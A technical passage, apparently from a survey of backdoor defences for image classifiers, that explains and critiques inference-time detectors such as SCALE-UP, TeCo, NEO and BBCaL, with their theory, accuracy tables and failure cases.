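The simplest explanation is that brightening doesn't change a trigger made only of pure black and white pixels. Black is 0, so it stays 0 when multiplied, and white is clipped back to 1. The trigger is therefore identical in all five copies, while the frog around it loses its colours and most of its detail. As the copies get brighter, the network has less and less evidence for any class other than the trigger's target.

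This can't be the whole explanation, even for patches. In the experiment that revealed the effect, the BadNets trigger was a 4×4 square of random pixel values. If those values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two-thirds of them reach the maximum of 1 at a multiplier of 3, and about 91 per cent do at 11, so the patch becomes close to a plain white square. Confidence in the target label still held up, so the network must have learned to respond to a range of bright patches as well as the exact one in its training data.

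Brightening affects triggers that cover the whole image differently. ISSBA hides its string in faint noise, which brightening amplifies in dark regions and erases in bright ones. If the noise raises a dark pixel from 0.05 to 0.06, multiplying by 11 increases the difference from 0.01 to 0.11. If it raises a brighter pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, the difference disappears because both values become 1. WaNet's warp shifts the picture's contents slightly, and brightening erases those shifts wherever the picture turns white. Pixel arithmetic gives no reason to expect the warp to survive better than the frog, yet SCALE-UP detects WaNet well.

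Guo and colleagues offer a theorem as a more general explanation. They assume that the network behaves like kernel regression, in which every training image votes for its own label and images closer to the input get more weight. The weight of a training image $x_i$ for an input $z$ is $K(z, x_i) = e^{-2\gamma\lVert z - x_i\rVert^2}$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The share of the vote for the target label is

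$$\phi_t(z) = \frac{\sum_{y_i = t} K(z, x_i) + \sum_j K(z, x'_j)}{\sum_i K(z, x_i) + \sum_j K(z, x'_j)},$$

where the $x_i$ are the clean training images and the $x'_j$ the poisoned ones. The theorem states that as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones, the model gives a triggered image the target label at every multiplier $n \ge 1$.

The proof compares distances at the pixels of the trigger. Let $v$ be the trigger's value at one pixel and $u$ the value there in a clean training image. After multiplication the suspect image has the value $nv$. Its squared distance from the clean image at that pixel exceeds its squared distance from a poisoned one by

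$$(nv - u)^2 - (nv - v)^2 = (v-u)^2 + 2(n-1)\,v\,(v-u).$$

Guo and colleagues assume that the last term averages to about zero. The rest of the expression is positive, so the brightened image is closer to the poisoned images than to the others. If the two groups are the same size, the poisoned images therefore outweigh the others in the vote.

That assumption depends on the trigger. For a white trigger, $v = 1$ and the last term is never negative, which helps the argument. For a dark grey trigger with $v = 0.2$ on a picture with $u = 0.5$, a multiplier of 11 gives $0.09 - 1.2 = -1.11$, so the brightened image is closer to the clean images.

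The theorem also assumes equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, which means that half the training set is poisoned. Guo and colleagues poisoned 5 to 10 per cent in their main tests, and Turner and colleagues needed only 0.15 per cent. At 5 per cent there are 19 clean images for each poisoned one, so a triggered image's closeness to the poisoned images at a few pixels no longer guarantees that they outweigh the clean ones. Guo and colleagues say the result also holds when the network overfits the poisoned images, but the proof doesn't cover that case or include clipping. It also assumes that a triggered image is a clean one with a fixed pattern laid over part of it, so it doesn't cover WaNet's warp or ISSBA's changing noise.

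Alternatively, triggered images may keep the target label because the network gives that label to strange images in general. Guo and colleagues mention earlier findings that ISSBA and WaNet make CIFAR-10 networks sensitive to noisy or unusual inputs, but they don't say which class such inputs receive. If it is the target label, a washed-out triggered frog would stay "bird" even with no trace of the trigger left, and a washed-out clean frog would change from "frog" to "bird". SPC would separate these two images, but it would also flag clean pictures of birds.

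In *IBD-PSC*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove a similar effect for amplifying a layer's parameters instead of the pixels. Under assumptions about how the features are distributed, once the features are large enough, a backdoored network assigns the target label even to inputs that it previously put in another class. Whether brightening pixels has the same effect is an open question. A defender could examine it with labels alone, by brightening clean images from many classes and checking whether their new labels concentrate in one class.

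### Accuracy in the original tests

Guo and colleagues tested SCALE-UP against six attacks. Four appeared earlier: BadNets, the label-consistent attack by Turner and colleagues, WaNet and ISSBA. PhysicalBA uses a patch whose position and appearance may change between training and use, as they would with a real sticker. TUAP is a clean-label attack whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, computed in advance to push images towards the target class. Tiny ImageNet is a dataset of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes. The table gives the AUROC for the basic version and for the version that uses clean images:

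| Attack | CIFAR-10, basic | CIFAR-10, with clean images | Tiny ImageNet, basic | Tiny ImageNet, with clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.947 |
| Label-consistent | 0.947 | 0.954 | 0.904 | 0.911 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| TUAP | 0.816 | 0.830 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.946 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
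| Average | 0.928 | 0.933 | 0.905 | 0.909 |

SCALE-UP's results against WaNet and ISSBA stand out. The three other detectors that worked without scores had AUROCs between 0.461 and 0.531 against WaNet on CIFAR-10, close to guessing. SCALE-UP did worst against TUAP on both datasets, and two of those three detectors did better against it. TUAP's faint pattern may be lost to clipping in bright areas, though Guo and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

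Using clean images improved the averages by only 0.005 and 0.004, and even that gain may not come from the adjustment, because the two versions may have been tested on different networks. According to the paper's appendix, Guo and colleagues trained the networks for the clean-image version with extra poisoned images aimed at other labels, to make the networks respond to noisy inputs more like clean networks.

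Guo and colleagues built the test sets from the clean test images, the triggered ones, and a copy of each image with random noise of magnitude 0.05 added. The attacks all had success rates of at least 97 per cent.

The Tiny ImageNet networks were poor classifiers. Clean accuracy was as low as 37 per cent in the backdoored networks, against 40 per cent for one without a backdoor. When a network is often wrong about clean images, brightening them probably changes its predictions easily, which lowers their SPC and makes them easier to distinguish from images with the trigger. A more accurate network might keep its predictions for clean images through more brightening. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP sometimes failed on handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They suspect that networks fit the clean images of such simple tasks so closely that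 brightening doesn't change those predictions either.

Training may also have made a difference. Guo and colleagues trained all their networks except the PhysicalBA ones without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly altering images during training. A network trained on clean images at many brightness levels would presumably keep predicting the same class when a clean image is brightened, which would raise the SPC of clean images.

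With a different network design, VGG-19, on Tiny ImageNet, the average AUROC fell to 0.868 for the basic version and 0.887 for the version with clean images. ISSBA dropped furthest, from 0.948 to 0.767 for the basic version, while TUAP rose from 0.763 to 0.858. The AUROC for one attack on one network design is therefore a poor predictor of the AUROC for another attack or design.

Brightening seems to help detect some attacks that adding noise misses. When Guo and colleagues replaced the bright copies with increasingly noisy ones, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was still 0.939 against BadNets but fell to 0.497 against WaNet and 0.421 against ISSBA. They suspect that noise damages a faint trigger spread across the image more easily than it damages a patch.

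### Changing the poisoning rate, the trigger or the training

An attacker who poisons fewer images may leave a weaker association between trigger and target label. Guo and colleagues tested this with BadNets on CIFAR-10, down to a poisoning rate of 0.4 per cent, or 200 images. At that rate the attack succeeded on fewer than 70 per cent of triggered images. The detection AUROC was above 0.95 for triggered images that received the target label, and above 0.8 for all triggered images.

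The two figures are consistent. Suppose 70 per cent of triggered images succeed and the detector separates them from clean images with an AUROC of 0.95, while the other 30 per cent behave like clean images and give an AUROC of 0.5. The overall AUROC is then $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.82$. The attacks the detector misses are mostly ones that fail, which matters little to a defender who only wants to block wrong answers but more to one who wants to know about attempted attacks.

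These results are better than the stated limitations suggest. Guo and colleagues warn that performance may "degrade sharply" when the attack success rate is low, because the method relies on the network overfitting the poisoned images. The test covered only BadNets, whose simple patch is easy to learn from few examples, so it doesn't show how well SCALE-UP detects a warp or a hidden string at low poisoning rates.

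Large patches defeat some detectors, particularly those that assume the trigger is small. SCALE-UP doesn't assume this, and its AUROC stayed above 0.93 on Tiny ImageNet when Guo and colleagues varied the size of the BadNets and PhysicalBA triggers.

SCALE-UP also varied the attack's targets. A source-specific backdoor works only on images of one class, so it can evade detectors that rely on a trigger working on any image. SCALE-UP's AUROC against this attack was 0.971 on CIFAR-10, the same as against ordinary BadNets. Planting several triggers for the same label made little difference, and when all ten classes were targets, the AUROC was still at least 0.883. The ten-target result counts against the idea that SPC works only because washed-out images fall into a single target class, since that would not explain why predictions stay consistent for the other nine. But this result is for patch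 triggers, so the question remains open for WaNet and ISSBA.

Guo and colleagues then trained a BadNets backdoor to evade SCALE-UP, and the detector's AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly below chance. They reply that weak random noise disables this backdoor's trigger but has little effect on an ordinary BadNets trigger. This protects a defender who also adds noise, but they didn't test a backdoor trained to evade both SCALE-UP and the noise test.

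### Why SPC fails

Later researchers traced many of SCALE-UP's errors to clipping. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) computed SPC with eleven multipliers from 2 to 12. For BadNets, triggered images scored higher than clean ones on average, but scores in both groups varied widely. For the blended attack, which was not among the six attacks Guo and colleagues tested, the two groups' score distributions were indistinguishable.

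Blending is a hard case for this test because brightening can erase the trigger. Suppose the attacker mixes in 20 per cent of a second picture $k$, so that each pixel becomes $0.2k + 0.8x$. At a multiplier of 3, any pixel with an original value above 0.42 reaches the ceiling even where $k$ is black, so $k$ no longer has any influence there. At 7, this happens to every pixel above 0.18. Pal and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 example in which the blended trigger has practically vanished at that multiplier, and the network stops returning the target label.

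Brightening can also hide a patch without changing its pixels. The BadNets example supplied with the software toolkit in *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023) uses a 3×3 pure white square. Multiplication and clipping leave the square unchanged but turn the picture around it white, so the square becomes invisible. Hou and colleagues give the same example. A black-and-white trigger would remain visible because its black pixels would stand out against the white.

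The test can also make the opposite error and flag a clean image. Pal and colleagues found that a dark object often keeps its shape through all the multiplications because its pixel values are low, so the network still recognises it and the SPC is high. Hou and colleagues point out that brightening does not change clean pictures made largely of pure black and white. Pal and colleagues also found less common cases in which the picture disappeared completely but the network still returned the original class, or in which scaling accidentally created a feature that the network associated with that class.

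Some of this may look worse in Pal and colleagues' experiments than it would for a deployed model. They searched a poisoned training set for triggered images, so the network had already trained on the clean images it was classifying. It may have memorised their labels, making its predictions change less under brightening than they would for new photographs.

### What the remedies require

Pal and colleagues change the image before brightening it. They subtract a small value $\tau$ from every pixel, so that bright triggers can still get brighter before reaching the maximum pixel value. They then multiply the result by a mask $m$ that keeps the part of the picture where the trigger acts and sets the rest to 0. Brightening multiplies the pixel values, so the masked part stays black, and a white square remains visible against it instead of disappearing into a white background. The mask also removes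 most of the frog from a clean image, so the network can't keep predicting "frog" from its outline.

Pal and colleagues score a copy +1 if it keeps the original class and −1 if it doesn't, so zero is a natural cut-off and the defender doesn't have to choose a threshold. The mask is hard to find without knowing the trigger. They search for it by alternating between finding the mask that makes the currently suspected images most consistent and revising which training images are suspects. The search compares the network's output probabilities and runs over the whole poisoned training set. It therefore suits someone who is cleaning data before releasing a model, but a customer who has only one image and a class name can't run it.

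Hou and colleagues avoid clipping by leaving the image alone. Pixels have a maximum value but a network's parameters do not, so their method multiplies parameters. It uses batch normalisation layers, which many image networks contain. Such a layer standardises each feature $a$ and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$b = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta,$$

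where $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The defender multiplies $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by a factor such as 1.5, starting with the last such layers and working backwards to produce several amplified versions of the network. The suspicion score is the average confidence that these versions give to the class the original network predicted. Amplifying a single layer required very large factors and gave unstable results, so Hou and colleagues amplify several layers at once.

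In CIFAR-10 networks whose trigger was a patch, a warp or a spatial transformation, amplifying more layers lowered confidence on clean images but barely changed it on triggered ones. In a network without a backdoor, confidence fell at nearly the same rate on both kinds of image. Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern when they brightened pixels, but amplifying layers doesn't turn pixels white. The defender needs access to the weights to amplify the layers, confidences to compute the score, and a few clean images to decide how many layers to amplify.

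Neither remedy is available under hard-label access, but the defender can still measure how much of each brightened copy has turned white before sending it. If almost the whole picture is white at a multiplier of 3, smaller multipliers such as 1.5 and 2 would preserve more of both the object and any trigger. The defender can also query a blank white image once. If the model assigns it the same class as a pale suspect image, a high SPC for that image is only weak evidence of a trigger. Both checks follow from how clipping works, but the experiments described above tested neither. They also assume that the service preserves brightness, since rescaling every image to a standard brightness before classification would undo part of the test.

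## Testing an image by corrupting, masking or altering it

SCALE-UP only brightens an image, so it fails when brightening erases the trigger. Other input-level tests damage the image in many ways, cover parts of it, or add noise in steps. They can also work from the predicted class alone, but they rest on conflicting assumptions about how these changes affect the model's prediction for a triggered image.

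### Comparing fifteen kinds of corruption

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced a detector called TeCo in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. They first corrupted test images in 15 standard ways, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity, and ran them through networks with five different backdoors. Accuracy on clean images fell at a similar rate under most of the corruptions, but the attack success rate on triggered images stayed high under some corruptions and fell sharply under others.

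TeCo tests a single image for the same unevenness:

1. Query the image and note the predicted class.
2. Apply one type of corruption at severity 1 and query again. If the class hasn't changed, try severity 2, and so on up to 5.
3. Record the severity at which the class first changes. If it never changes, record 6.
4. Repeat for all 15 types, which gives the numbers $L_1, \dots, L_{15}$.
5. Compute their standard deviation and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold $\gamma$:

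$$\mathrm{TeCo}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\big(L_k - \bar L\big)^2}.$$

This takes at most 76 queries, and fewer when labels change early. Here is a smaller version with four corruptions, applied to a clean frog and to a frog with a trigger for "bird":

| | Noise | Blur | Fog | JPEG | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Frog with the trigger | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3.75 | 2.28 |

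With a threshold of 1, the defender accepts the first image and flags the second. The two means are almost the same, so a test that measured only how long the label lasts on average would miss this trigger.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the unevenness comes from what they call dual-target training. A backdoored network learns two tasks at once, to recognise frogs from their content and to predict "bird" when the trigger is present. The second task is a shortcut that depends on one narrow feature, which some corruptions damage more than others. Blur might wipe out a fine pattern that fog leaves intact. A clean frog has many features that identify it as a frog, so different corruptions degrade the prediction at more similar rates.

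As evidence, they tracked three networks during training and found that clean and triggered images responded to corruption less similarly as the networks learned the backdoor. This fits the explanation, but many things change together as a network trains, so it doesn't establish the cause.

### TeCo's accuracy

The main tests covered seven attacks, five datasets and four network designs, two convolutional and two vision transformers. The attackers poisoned 10 per cent of the training data. Four of the attacks, BadNets, the blended attack, WaNet and ISSBA, appeared earlier. The other three are LF, whose trigger avoids the high-frequency traces that some detectors check for; the input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image; and LIRA, which learns a trigger too subtle for people to notice.

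Liu and colleagues report AUROC and the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that carry a trigger) and recall (the share of triggered images that the detector flags), so it is low if either one is low. They tested each attack on ten combinations of dataset and network, except LF, which they tested on eight. Averaging their figures for each attack gives:

| Attack | Mean AUROC | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Mean F1 |
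|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.914 | 0.682 | 0.987 | 0.913 |
| Blended | 0.950 | 0.917 | 0.982 | 0.954 |
| LF | 0.947 | 0.834 | 0.993 | 0.946 |
| Input-aware | 0.923 | 0.811 | 0.990 | 0.922 |
| WaNet | 0.947 | 0.888 | 0.987 | 0.938 |
| LIRA | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.999 | 0.943 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.868 | 0.983 | 0.950 |

TeCo's lowest average is against BadNets, the simplest attack and the one SCALE-UP detected best on CIFAR-10. Its worst single result, 0.682, is for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a small vision transformer. One possible reason, which Liu and colleagues don't test, is that a solid patch survives nearly every corruption, so the 15 numbers for an image with the patch would be uniformly high instead of uneven.

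The choice of target label had little effect on detection. Across 30 networks with blended, ISSBA or WaNet backdoors, aimed at ten different traffic signs, the AUROC was never below 0.874.

The F1 scores overstate how well TeCo would work in practice, because Liu and colleagues calculated each one at the threshold that gave the best result. A defender couldn't find that threshold without knowing which images carry triggers. With a fixed threshold of 1, TeCo classified about 79 per cent of images correctly on average, but only 65 per cent on Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet. The average AUROC there was 0.969, so the scores ranked the images well, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Although TeCo can score an image without any clean data, a defender would probably need some clean images to set the threshold.

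Liu and colleagues also tried lower maximum severities. If the defender stops at severity 1, every $L_k$ is either 1 or 2, and the score reduces to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the share of corruptions that change the label. This score peaks at 0.5, when half of them do. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the average AUROC was almost identical for every maximum from 1 to 5. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the AUROC averaged 0.884 over the five settings, compared with 0.920 when the defender used all five severities.

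Finally, they trained backdoors to evade TeCo on CIFAR-10. The outcome depended on the attack:

- The AUROC against BadNets fell from 0.911 to between 0.58 and 0.67, but the backdoor suffered badly. Its success rate dropped from 95 per cent to 74 per cent or less, and the network's clean accuracy from 92 per cent to 85 per cent or less.
- LF remained fairly easy to detect, with an AUROC of at least 0.859.
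- The AUROC against ISSBA fell from 0.868 to 0.591 in the best case for the attacker. The backdoor still worked on 92 per cent of triggered images, down from 97 per cent, and clean accuracy slipped from 93 to 90 per cent.

Liu and colleagues conclude that attackers lose performance when they evade TeCo. For ISSBA on CIFAR-10, the loss was small, and many attackers would accept it. The same evasion worked poorly on traffic signs and CIFAR-100, where TeCo's AUROC was still 0.91.

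### Covering the trigger

If the trigger is a small patch, a defender can look for it by covering parts of the image. For example, if a Post-it note on a stop sign triggers the prediction "speed limit", covering the note should change the prediction back to "stop". *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019) introduced a detector called NEO based on this idea.

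The colour of the cover matters. A yellow square placed over a yellow Post-it note would leave the trigger in place. NEO therefore sorts the image's pixels into three colour clusters and uses the centre of the largest one. A small trigger rarely contributes enough pixels to set the dominant colour. The method then has two stages:

1. Place a square of the dominant colour at random positions, 400 in the experiments, and note each position where the predicted class changes.
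2. For each such position, copy the pixels that the square covered and paste them at the same place on clean images. If more than a set share of these images change class, treat the pixels as the trigger.

The second stage is necessary because covering part of a clean image can also change its label. For example, a square over the number on a speed-limit sign hides information that the network needs. Pasting that number onto other signs should rarely change their class, whereas a real trigger changes the class of most images that receive it. To set the share of images that must change class for a patch to count as a trigger, Udeshi and colleagues measured how often pasting random pieces of clean images changed a prediction, and chose a value well above that rate.

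They tested NEO on streams of 500 images, 50 of which carried a trigger. The three networks classified US traffic signs, faces and handwritten digits:

| Network | Triggered images flagged, first stage | Triggered images flagged, both stages | Clean images flagged, first stage | Clean images flagged, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 40 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 15 of 450 | 8 of 450 |
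| Faces | 43 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 39 of 450 | 0 of 450 |
| Digits | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 450 | 0 of 450 |

Pasting made the biggest difference for faces, where it removed all 39 false alarms without losing a single detection.

Besides detecting a backdoor, NEO lets the defender see what the trigger looks like from the pasted pixels, and covering the trigger often restores the image's correct label. When Udeshi and colleagues put a yellow square on 547 stop signs, the traffic-sign network classified 5 per cent of them correctly. After NEO covered the squares, the network classified 74 per cent correctly, compared with 92 per cent for the clean originals.

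NEO runs a full search on every image until it finds a trigger, then checks only that position in later images. In the slowest test, where the first traffic sign with a trigger appeared 80 per cent of the way through the stream, processing 500 images took more than nine hours.

NEO works only on what Udeshi and colleagues call a localised trigger, which fits inside a square covering a small fraction of the image. A small square cannot cover a blended picture, a warp or a hidden string spread over every pixel. Covering one piece leaves most of the trigger active, and pasting that piece onto another image transfers too little of it to change the label. Udeshi and colleagues list distributed triggers as NEO's characteristic weakness.

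The square also has to be the right size. NEO assumes the defender knows how big the trigger is, according to the documentation for the *input_filtering* module of TrojanVision, a backdoor toolkit. The search is unreliable if the square is only slightly larger than the trigger. The independent tests in *SecurityNet* (2023) used 200 random 4×4 squares on 32×32 images. Only one of the 841 possible positions fully covers a 3×3 patch in the extreme corner. If every position is equally likely, 200 attempts have about a 21 per cent chance of covering the patch fully. Partial cover may be enough to disable a trigger, so the detection rate could be higher. A larger square would find the patch more easily but would also hide more of the object and change more clean labels.

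NEO detected 86 of 100 triggered CIFAR-10 images when the trigger was half-transparent, and 96 of 100 when two different triggers targeted the same class. The original version failed against a source-specific backdoor, whose trigger works only on images from certain classes, because most of the clean images used in the second stage came from other classes. Udeshi and colleagues fixed this by pasting the patch only onto clean images of the class the model predicted when the square covered the trigger. If covering a patch changes the prediction from "horse" to "automobile", the defender pastes the patch onto clean images of automobiles. This version detected 91 of 100 triggered images.

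### A causal account of noise

TeCo's results suggest that triggers differ in which kinds of damage they survive. In *BBCaL*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) use causal graphs to try to predict which triggers survive one kind of damage, random noise. In these diagrams, an arrow from one thing to another means the first influences the second.

A clean image $I$ consists of an object and a background, and it determines the prediction $Y$, so the causal graph contains the arrow $I \to Y$. An attacker $A$ adds a second route, $I \leftarrow A \to Y$, by changing both the image and its training label, and this route dominates on triggered images. The attacker is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together even though neither causes the other.

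The defender can't see which route produced a prediction, so Hu and colleagues use counterfactuals, altered versions of the image that show what the network would have predicted if the image had been different. They make them by adding noise. If $\delta(x)$ is the change that the trigger makes to an image $x$, adding noise $n$ to the triggered image gives

$$x + \delta(x) + n = (x + n) + \delta(x).$$

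The right-hand side describes a new image, $x+n$, with the old trigger on it. A trigger that works on every image should also work on this one, so the label should stay the same even under heavy noise. A trigger made specially for $x$ doesn't fit $x+n$, so the label should change with very little noise. Clean images should fall in between, keeping their labels under light noise and gradually losing them as the noise gets stronger.

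Hu and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10. As the noise increased, accuracy on clean images declined steadily. The success rates of BadNets and the blended attack hardly changed, while those of WaNet and ISSBA dropped sharply after a small amount of noise.

WaNet fits the result better than it fits the explanation. Nguyen and Tran apply the same warp to every image. Warping a noisy picture gives the warped picture plus warped noise, which looks much like any other noise. A noisy WaNet image is therefore close to a correctly triggered version of a noisy photograph, and by the argument above its label should not change. A simpler explanation is that noise hides the tiny shifts that the network has learned to recognise. Nguyen and Tran also trained the network to ignore other warps, which may have made the trigger easier to disrupt. Both explanations are inferred from the attack's design.

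### Counting noise levels until the label changes

Hu and colleagues turn the pattern into a detector, BBCaL, by making seven copies of the suspect image with increasing noise. The flip position score is the number of copies before the label first differs from that of copy 1:

| Copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | frog | frog | frog | frog | cat | cat | cat | 4 |
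| Frog with a patch | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | bird | 7 |
| Frog with a warp | bird | frog | frog | cat | cat | cat | cat | 1 |

The defender accepts scores in the middle and flags those at either end. The published description leaves two details unclear, and both affect whether the test can catch fragile triggers.

Hu and colleagues give the range of accepted scores as 1 to 6. If that range includes 1, the detector accepts the warped frog and flags only images whose label never changes. They report that BBCaL detected 90 per cent of WaNet images on CIFAR-10, so their program presumably treats a score of 1 as suspicious.

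The other is the amount of noise in the first copy. An appendix says the noise levels start at 0, which makes copy 1 the original image, but the example in the main text contains no zero. If copy 1 is already noisy, a very fragile trigger has stopped working before the comparison begins. The warped frog would then be classified as "frog" from the start, just like a clean one. Anyone reimplementing the test should start from the unaltered image.

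Hu and colleagues support the middle case, clean images, with a theorem that a clean image keeps its class until the noise passes a certain threshold. The theorem is based on the kernel model that Guo and colleagues used for SCALE-UP. The printed threshold seems to be missing a minus sign, because under the proof's assumptions its numerator is negative and its denominator is positive, so any noise would exceed it.

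Even with the sign corrected, a single threshold is misleading. In a model that represents each of two classes by one typical image, the decision boundary is flat. For any flat boundary, the share of noisy copies that keep their label is $\Phi(r/\sigma)$, where $r$ is the image's distance from the boundary and $\sigma$ is the noise level. That share is 98 per cent when $\sigma$ is half of $r$, 84 per cent when the two are equal, and 69 per cent when $\sigma$ is twice $r$. This supports the claim that clean predictions change gradually, but it also means that a score based on one copy per noise level is rather random, and that a clean image very close to the boundary can change class as quickly as a warped one.

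The AUROC figures for nine attacks are:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Blended | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| WaNet | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| ISSBA | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Clean-label | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| SIG (a wave pattern over the image) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Adaptive blended | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Filter (a photo filter) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
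| DFST (a sunset style) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

SCALE-UP averaged between 0.64 and 0.70 in the same tests. BBCaL's advantage is largest for triggers that cover the whole image, such as the blended picture and the wave pattern. BBCaL's average precision was between 0.74 and 0.80, so about one in four or five flagged images was clean.

Photo filters and style changes are hard for BBCaL to detect because they fit neither kind of trigger in the theory. Hu and colleagues found that the first light noise doesn't change the label of such an image, though it does change a warped image's. As the noise increases, the label changes sooner than a clean image's would, so the score falls near the middle of the range, among the clean images. BBCaL's AUROC was 0.76 on a composite attack, which they put in the same group because its trigger is also meaningful image content.

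This problem did not occur in a network with both a BadNets and a WaNet backdoor, where the patched images scored high, the warped ones scored low, and the AUROC was 0.91. Hu and colleagues also report satisfactory detection of a BadNets backdoor trained to evade BBCaL, but they did not test evasive backdoors that use a warp or a hidden string as the trigger.

### Removing triggers with a diffusion model

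A defender who only wants correct answers doesn't have to decide whether an image contains a trigger. *Lite-BD* (2026) distinguishes detectors from purification methods, which try to destroy any trigger before the image reaches the classifier. One purification method, *SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images back into clean ones.

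SampDetox first adds light noise to the whole image and restores it with a diffusion model, which should destroy faint triggers. It then compares the restored image with the original. The restoration should leave ordinary content nearly unchanged but alter a conspicuous trigger, because the diffusion model was not trained on it. SampDetox adds strong noise wherever the two versions differ and restores the image again.

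To use SampDetox, the defender needs the image and a diffusion model trained on similar pictures without triggers. Cleaning the image requires no queries to the classifier or access to its weights or scores, and the defender then submits only the cleaned version. SampDetox doesn't report whether the image contained a trigger, so the defender never learns that an attack took place. The defender could turn it into a detector by querying the original too and checking whether the two labels differ, but this would also flag a clean image if the restoration changed its class.

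The design is based on an experiment in which Yang and colleagues compared how visible the triggers of ten attacks were with how much noise they survived. Faint triggers stopped working with only a little noise, and all the triggers that survived strong noise were easy to see. This offers another explanation for BBCaL's results, since a trigger may be fragile because it is faint rather than because it was made for one image.

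Experiments have given conflicting results on whether patch triggers, such as BadNets, are stable. In Yang and colleagues' examples, a BadNets image lost its target label at a noise share of 0.075, almost the same as a WaNet image at 0.072, while a SIG image kept its label until 0.432. Hu and colleagues found BadNets far more stable than WaNet. So did Guo and colleagues, whose noise-based version of SCALE-UP detected BadNets well and WaNet no better than chance. Two of the three experiments therefore support stable patches. But the result may depend on the size and contrast of the patch and on how the network was trained, so a defender can't tell from the name "BadNets" alone whether to expect a stable trigger.

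### Stable, fragile or uneven

The conflict between these tests shows up clearly in the numbers that TeCo records. Take the two frogs from the first example and add two more triggered images, one whose label survives everything and one whose label changes at the lightest damage:

| | Noise | Blur | Fog | JPEG | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
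| Uneven trigger | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3.75 | 2.28 |
| Stable trigger | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Fragile trigger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

TeCo flags only the uneven trigger and rates the stable and fragile ones as less suspicious than the clean frog image. A test that flags an unusually high mean catches only the stable trigger. One that also flags an unusually low mean catches the fragile trigger too, but still misses the uneven one.

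Each assumption fails for some real attacks. Labels change when images with blended triggers are brightened, and when noise is added to images with WaNet or ISSBA triggers. A detector that looks only for fragile labels would miss the patch triggers that survived noise in Hu and colleagues' tests. BBCaL looks for both unusually stable and unusually fragile labels, so it misses triggers whose labels change at about the same noise level as a clean image's, as happens with photo filters and sunset styles.

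TeCo's assumption should fail for a trigger that every corruption affects in the same way. Ngo and colleagues' signature backdoor is a likely example, because practically any corruption would invalidate the signature, making all 15 numbers 1 and the score 0. This follows from the two designs, but neither group tested the combination.

Clean images can violate the assumptions too. A model may give a large, clear stop sign the same label under every corruption, but change its label for a blurry picture near the decision boundary as soon as the picture is corrupted. A network trained on noisy images but not on blurred ones would probably tolerate noise better than blur even when the images are clean of triggers, which would raise their TeCo scores.

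A defender who runs TeCo could compute the mean as well as the standard deviation without more queries, and flag an image if either is unusual. This would catch all three triggers in the table, but it would also raise the false alarms of both tests. The defender would also need clean images to learn which means are normal for the network.

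## Auditing a whole model through its predicted classes

A company deciding whether to install a classifier has to check the whole model, usually from only the classes it predicts for clean images. AEVA, by Guo and colleagues, looks for the smallest changes that make the model assign clean images to each class. A later method, Model X-ray, maps the predicted classes across large regions of input space. A defender with a trusted copy of the model can also compare the two.

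### Why AEVA doesn't search for the trigger

Many white-box detectors, such as Neural Cleanse, try to reconstruct the trigger. For each class $t$ they look for a mask $m$, which is 1 at the trigger's pixels and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern $\Delta$ that together send every clean image $x_i$ to $t$:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_i \ell_t\big((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\Delta\big) + \beta\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

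The loss $\ell_t$ is small when the model gives $t$ a high probability, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the last term favours small triggers. If one class needs a much smaller trigger than the rest, that class is probably the target label.

This search is very hard with labels alone. The estimator that recovers a gradient from labels works only at the decision boundary, and an image carrying a wrong guess at the trigger is usually far from that boundary. Correcting one pixel of the guess then changes no labels, so the defender can't tell that the guess improved.

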